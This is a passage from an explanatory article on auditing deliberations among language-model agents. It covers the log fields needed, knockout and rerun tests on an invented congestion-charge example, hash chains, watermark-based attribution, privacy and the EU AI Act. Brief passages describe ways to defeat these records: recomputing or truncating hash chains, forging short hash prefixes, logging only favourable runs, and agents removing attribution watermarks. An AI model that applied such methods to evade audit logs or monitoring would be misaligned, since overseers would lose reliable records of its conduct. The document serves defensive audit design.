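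Giving every argument the same strength would avoid these judgments, but a weak argument would then count as much as a good one. When the researchers tried this, the effect on the final gap between debaters was too uncertain to show whether graded strengths matter. They recommend calibrating the scores for each new subject and, where appropriate, having people who take part in the deliberation check them. A researcher could also replay the same debate with scores from different groups, such as religious and secular raters, to test whether the choice of raters changes the agent's final position, for example from supporting euthanasia to opposing it.

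## What a deliberation log must contain and how to audit it

The Belief Engine records why an agent's stored stance changed, but most deliberations leave only messages, votes and a final statement. To find out why an agent changed its answer, an auditor has to rerun parts of the discussion with one thing changed, so the log must contain every input to the original run.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) specifies a log for deliberations in which hundreds or thousands of people contribute and a language model drafts a group statement. Software first sorts the contributions into themes. A model then drafts statements with links to their sources, and people challenge, revise and vote on the drafts. This is a proposal with no reported implementation results, and its worked example is hypothetical.

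### The fields of the proposed log

Each contribution gets a record with these fields:

- an anonymised participant identifier and the participant's role
- the time and the round
- the original text
- an optional stance label and type of claim
- links to outside evidence
- tags for the emotions expressed
- warnings about suspected spam or coordinated flooding

The log also keeps the map of themes at each stage, the candidate statements, the records of human review and the final statement.

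The original text matters most for an audit because the stance, claim and emotion labels are interpretations that someone can redo from it. An auditor would also need to know which person or model assigned each label, but the listed fields don't include this.

### From a clause back to its sources

The system splits a statement into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens and scores the similarity between each clause and each contribution. It adjusts these scores using knockout tests and explicit citations between participants. It then produces a support set for each clause, listing the contributions that probably influenced it, with weights and a margin of uncertainty. A participant could look up what their contribution influenced, or why a clause appears. In a sample answer, the system attributes a clause to contributions 47 and 92 with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09.

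Similarity alone is weak evidence of a link. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a treatment relieves a symptom, which will match papers about that treatment and symptom even if they refute the claim. A clause in favour of a new road could likewise closely match a contribution against the road.

In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft's best match with this group scores 0.52, below the proposed threshold of 0.7. One member objects that a clause mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three alternative wordings, and a knockout test gives an influence score of 0.72. The member then chooses a new wording. The influence score doesn't show whether the complaint was resolved, because a contribution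 can influence a clause that still omits the contribution's main point.

### The knockout test

A knockout test removes a contribution, has the model regenerate the clause, and compares the two versions. Zaghouani gives no formula for the influence score and does not say how many times to regenerate the clause.

Suppose an auditor has the model write the clause 20 times from all the contributions, and 16 versions mention wheelchair-accessible vehicles. She then removes contribution 47 and has the model write the clause another 20 times, and only 6 versions mention them. That drop is good evidence that the contribution mattered. Regenerating the clause just once without it would not be good evidence, because one version in five leaves out the vehicles even when the contribution is included.

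The test can also miss influence when several people make the same point. If contributions 47 and 92 both ask for accessible vehicles, removing either one might leave the count at 15 or 16, while removing both reduces it to 2. Neither person would then get any credit under one-at-a-time tests, and the most widely shared views could appear to have the least influence. It would help to remove all the contributions on a theme at once, and the auditor could also replace them with unrelated text, like the placebo in the debate experiments.

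Zaghouani estimates that knockout tests would take 15 minutes for 500 participants and 18 hours for 50,000, and would cost 50% to 60% more than similarity scores alone. Repeating each test 20 times would cost considerably more.

### What to record about AI participants

Zaghouani's design is for human participants and deliberately excludes discussions between autonomous models. A log can never contain everything that led a person to an opinion, but it can contain nearly all the input that led an agent to an answer. This requires more fields:

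| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | The same product name may later refer to a different model |
| Full system prompt, including the persona | One extra instruction can change how an agent plays a character |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | They affect how much repeated answers vary |
| Order of messages | Later speakers may have read more than earlier ones |
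| Everything each agent could see at each turn | An agent cannot use a fact or respond to a message that is missing from its prompt |
| Private answers before and after | An agent may agree in public and disagree in private |
| Judge's model, settings and full prompt | A different judge may label the same reply differently |

Prompts may also change during a deliberation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends saving each version of a prompt and recording who changed it and when. It also recommends recording approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for each. In a deliberation, these records would show who chose the personas and who approved a new instruction between rounds.

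### A published example

Yao's study of opinion diversity comes close to meeting these requirements. The paper prints the discussion prompts and examples of the persona prompts, and the code repository contains all 20 personas in full. The prompts show that agents in later rounds read the previous rounds and any messages already posted in the current one. The fifth speaker in a round therefore reads four more messages than the first, so speaking order could affect the result.

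Yao also lists the sampling settings and the name of each model. Some names are specific, but one is just "deepseek-chat", with no version number. Yao dates the calls to between mid-March and late April 2026, so an auditor could narrow down the version but might not be able to identify it with certainty.

Every results file includes part of a hash of the prompt for the model that extracted the opinions. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length, and changing one character produces a completely different string. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published prompt and check that it starts with f6fbb4f1, the value in the files. A match suggests that the researcher didn't mix up two versions, but it doesn't prove that the model received this prompt.

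Eight hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion values, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. Someone could therefore substitute another prompt by adding spaces and line breaks until its hash began with the same eight characters. Recording the full 64 characters would make this infeasible. The hash also covers only the extraction prompt, so it can't be used to detect changes to the personas.

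The release does not include the agents' raw replies, so a reader can recalculate the summary figures but cannot find out why a particular agent changed its answer. A reader could also repeat the study, which cost about $600 for roughly 300,000 responses, but that would produce new replies.

One of Yao's follow-up experiments shows how to check the effect of an instruction. Yao generated the first round of a discussion once and reused it under four instructions for the later rounds, keeping the model, personas, speaker order and settings fixed. When the instruction told agents to seek agreement, the average distance between opinions fell from 0.723 to 0.690. Because all four discussions started from identical text, differences in the first round cannot explain the result.

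### Auditing one change of position

Suppose five agents discuss whether a city should charge cars to enter its centre. One agent, playing a shop owner, opposes the charge in its private answer before the discussion and supports it afterwards. During the discussion, it reads one message from each of the other four agents, including a detailed one labelled "transport economist".

The auditor is testing the claim that the other agents' messages changed the shop owner's answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that an auditor should first specify the applicable policy, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable". Here, the auditor decides in advance to accept the claim if the messages raise support by at least 20 percentage points and the 95%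 interval excludes zero.

She first reads the two private answers and reruns the judge's prompt on them. If the second answer is "I could accept a charge if small shops were exempt", the judge may have recorded conditional support as full support.

She then runs five tests, each 50 times. In every test that includes the other agents, she reuses their saved messages so only the shop owner's answer can vary. The results below are invented.

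| Test | Log fields required | Final answers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat unchanged | Model version, settings, full prompt and messages in order | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Reword the question | Exact question and its place in the prompt | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Swap the persona | System prompt, with the persona marked separately | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Remove the peers | Everything the agent could see, and the final instruction | 9 of 50 (18%) |
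| Relabel the speaker | Speaker labels exactly as the agent saw them | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The auditor repeats the final question unchanged, and the agent supports the charge in 41 of 50 repeats, so its original final answer was typical. If only 5 of 50 had supported it, the original answer would have been unusual, or the provider might have changed the model. The auditor also repeats the opening question, and the agent opposes the charge 47 times out of 50. If it had opposed the charge only 26 times, the apparent change of position might be just random variation in the answers of an evenly divided agent.

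When the auditor **rewords the question**, support falls by 4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 12. This shows no clear effect of wording, though 50 runs are too few to rule out a moderate one. A drop to 15 of 50 would mean that the agent's answer depended heavily on the wording. The auditor should also reverse the question ("Should cars enter free?") to check whether the agent tends to say yes to either version.

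The auditor replaces the shop owner with a retired bus driver. The model has to write a new opening reply as the bus driver, because the original one mentions the shop. It opposes the charge in 45 of 50 openings and supports it in 43 of 50 final answers, so the change from opposition to support doesn't depend on anything specific to the shop owner. If the bus driver had kept opposing the charge, the auditor would look for something in the shop owner's description that made the messages persuasive. She should also reword the original description as a baseline.

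In the test that removes the peers, the agent receives the same instruction to reconsider but sees no messages from the others. Support is 64 points lower, with an interval from 49 to 79, which meets the auditor's rule. If 38 of 50 had still supported the charge, reconsidering alone would explain most of the change. The auditor could add a placebo run here too.

To test the effect of the speaker's label, the auditor changes it from "transport economist" to "local resident" and leaves the message unchanged. Support falls by 34 points, with an interval from 17 to 51, but remains 30 points higher than with no messages. Much of the messages' effect therefore depends on a label that the organisers assigned and the agent could not check, though the text and the other messages still matter.

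The auditor can also estimate the probability that the messages were necessary for this particular change. Runs end in support 82 times out of 100 with the messages and 18 times out of 100 without them. At most 18 of those 82 runs would have ended in support anyway, so the messages were necessary in at least 64 of the 82, or 78%. This calculation treats the measured rates as exact, and it doesn't show whether the economist's argument was good.

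None of the tests relies on the agent's own explanation, since an agent may write its reasons after its answer is fixed. The tests do require access to the original model. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the claim cannot be settled, because a newer version would be a different agent. Organisers can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

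An audit is only as good as the log it uses. In an append-only log, the software adds new records but does not edit or delete old ones. A hash chain makes later changes detectable by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record n)

If someone alters the fifth message, h₅ no longer matches, and neither do any of the hashes after it.

Anyone who controls the log's storage can get around this by changing a record and recalculating the whole chain, as *AuditWeave* (2026) notes of the system it describes. Deleting the most recent records is easier still. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that ended earlier. The remedy for both is to give the latest hash and the number of records to someone outside the organisation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that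 trusting the operator to vouch for a log fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. The organisers of a civic deliberation could send the latest hash to every participant after each round.

A chain also cannot show that the records were true or complete when the software wrote them. The organisers could run a discussion ten times and log only the run that ended in agreement, and the chain would still be valid. Zhao therefore treats completeness as a separate condition, which requires a record that the agent does not write. In an example constructed for teaching, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it, a mismatch that the agent's log alone would not reveal. For a deliberation, the model provider's usage records could reveal the nine missing runs.

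A conversation can branch when a user edits an earlier prompt or asks for a new reply, and *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying transcripts, allows for this. An auditor's reruns are branches too. The log should record where each rerun left the original discussion, so that nobody later mistakes the rerun for the original.

### Gaps in current research on provenance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and which evidence supports their conclusions. They stress that evidence can influence an agent without supporting its conclusion, as when a false item in its memory causes an action. Similarly, a message with an invented traffic statistic could change the shop owner's answer. Removing the message would show its influence, but someone would still have to check whether the statistic was true.

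The survey, from June 2026, identifies three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as checking claims, finding the cause of a failure and recovering from it.
- None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- Few works report protecting their records against tampering.

The researchers started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so they may have missed relevant research. They also had no independent second coder, and 17 of the 71 works had not passed peer review.

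Most logs list events in order of time, which does not show which events depended on which. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the missing links after a run. It separates exact links, such as a later step that uses the same file name, from links that a model inferred from similar content. This distinction would matter in a deliberation because an agent can adopt an argument without naming its source, so most links would be inferred. The researchers have annotated ten runs containing 234 links by hand, and their full evaluation is still under way.

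There is also no agreed way to measure how easy an output is to audit. Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. The last two would be especially useful for a group statement, because a smooth summary can hide disagreement and participants may not have hours to trace a single sentence.

### Attributing text when the logs are lost

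Someone may copy a discussion into a report without the agents' names, or the organisers may lose the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out which agent wrote each passage, but the agents have to prepare for it in advance.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of its tokens as it writes. The resulting pattern is a kind of watermark. An auditor who holds all the keys later calculates how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern:

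f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ xⱼ(a)

Here xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits the key of agent a, and the sum covers the w tokens that start at position t. The auditor marks a boundary where the best-fitting agent changes.

In discussions among four to six agents, the watermarking method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two other watermarks adapted to the task reached 74% to 84%, and language models given only the text stayed below 33%. A second experiment tested whether the recovered names helped to identify the agent responsible for a failure. Three existing procedures identified the right agent 33% to 54% of the time with the original names intact, and at most 4% of the time with the names removed. With the recovered names, they were right 22% to 24% of the time, so an investigator would still blame the wrong agent, or none, in about three cases out of four.

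The method assumes that the agents cooperate, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. Nian and colleagues did not test agents that try to remove or forge the signal. The method also needs control over token probabilities, which many commercial services do not give their customers. Even if it works perfectly, it identifies only who wrote the words, so if one model drafts the final statement, the whole text will carry that model's pattern, whichever participants supplied the ideas.

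### Privacy, consent and deletion

The fields that help an auditor also make people easier to identify. An anonymised identifier does little to protect a participant who writes "I have used a wheelchair since the crash on Mill Road". An agent's log can also contain personal data if its persona copies the details and opinions of a real person, as in the simulations based on the DEBATE dataset.

Zaghouani acknowledges that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly, and that others could use the map of opinions for surveillance. Zaghouani proposes tiered consent, which specifies who may see the links between people and clauses, and deleting data that nobody needs after the deliberation. Another proposal is to apply differential privacy to published totals, adding random noise so that it is hard to tell whether any one person's data is included.

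Yao's study also collected data from 27 human raters. Its consent page listed the data collected, including timing and how far participants scrolled, and explained how long the researcher would keep the data and how to withdraw. Only de-identified judgments are public. Participants in a deliberation would need similar detail, and would also need to know whether their words go to a commercial model provider and whether auditors may rerun the discussion with their contribution removed or altered.

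Withdrawal is hard to reconcile with an append-only log. The organisers can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. But a plain hash can reveal a short answer. If the deleted text was "support" or "oppose", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the organisers can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

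Deletion also has to reach every copy. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. In a deliberation, that material could include a theme summary, a support set or another agent's reply that quotes the person. After complete deletion, however, auditors can no longer repeat any test that needs the deleted text.

### Whether the EU's record-keeping duty applies

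Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The EU has deferred this duty. According to Zhao, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I.

Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no category for public deliberation, so an advisory discussion about a congestion charge would probably not count as high-risk. It does include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. An AI panel that publishes recommendations to voters before a referendum could fall into this category, depending on its intended purpose. A system that helps a court or a formal mediator interpret facts and law could also count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems developed and used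 solely for scientific research, which should cover most experiments with debating agents.

Even if the duty applied, the resulting log might not support the tests above. Article 12 requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it does not mention personas, private answers or what each agent could see. As Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim either. The organisers would have to choose those records before the deliberation began, because they could not recover a missing prompt or private answer afterwards.
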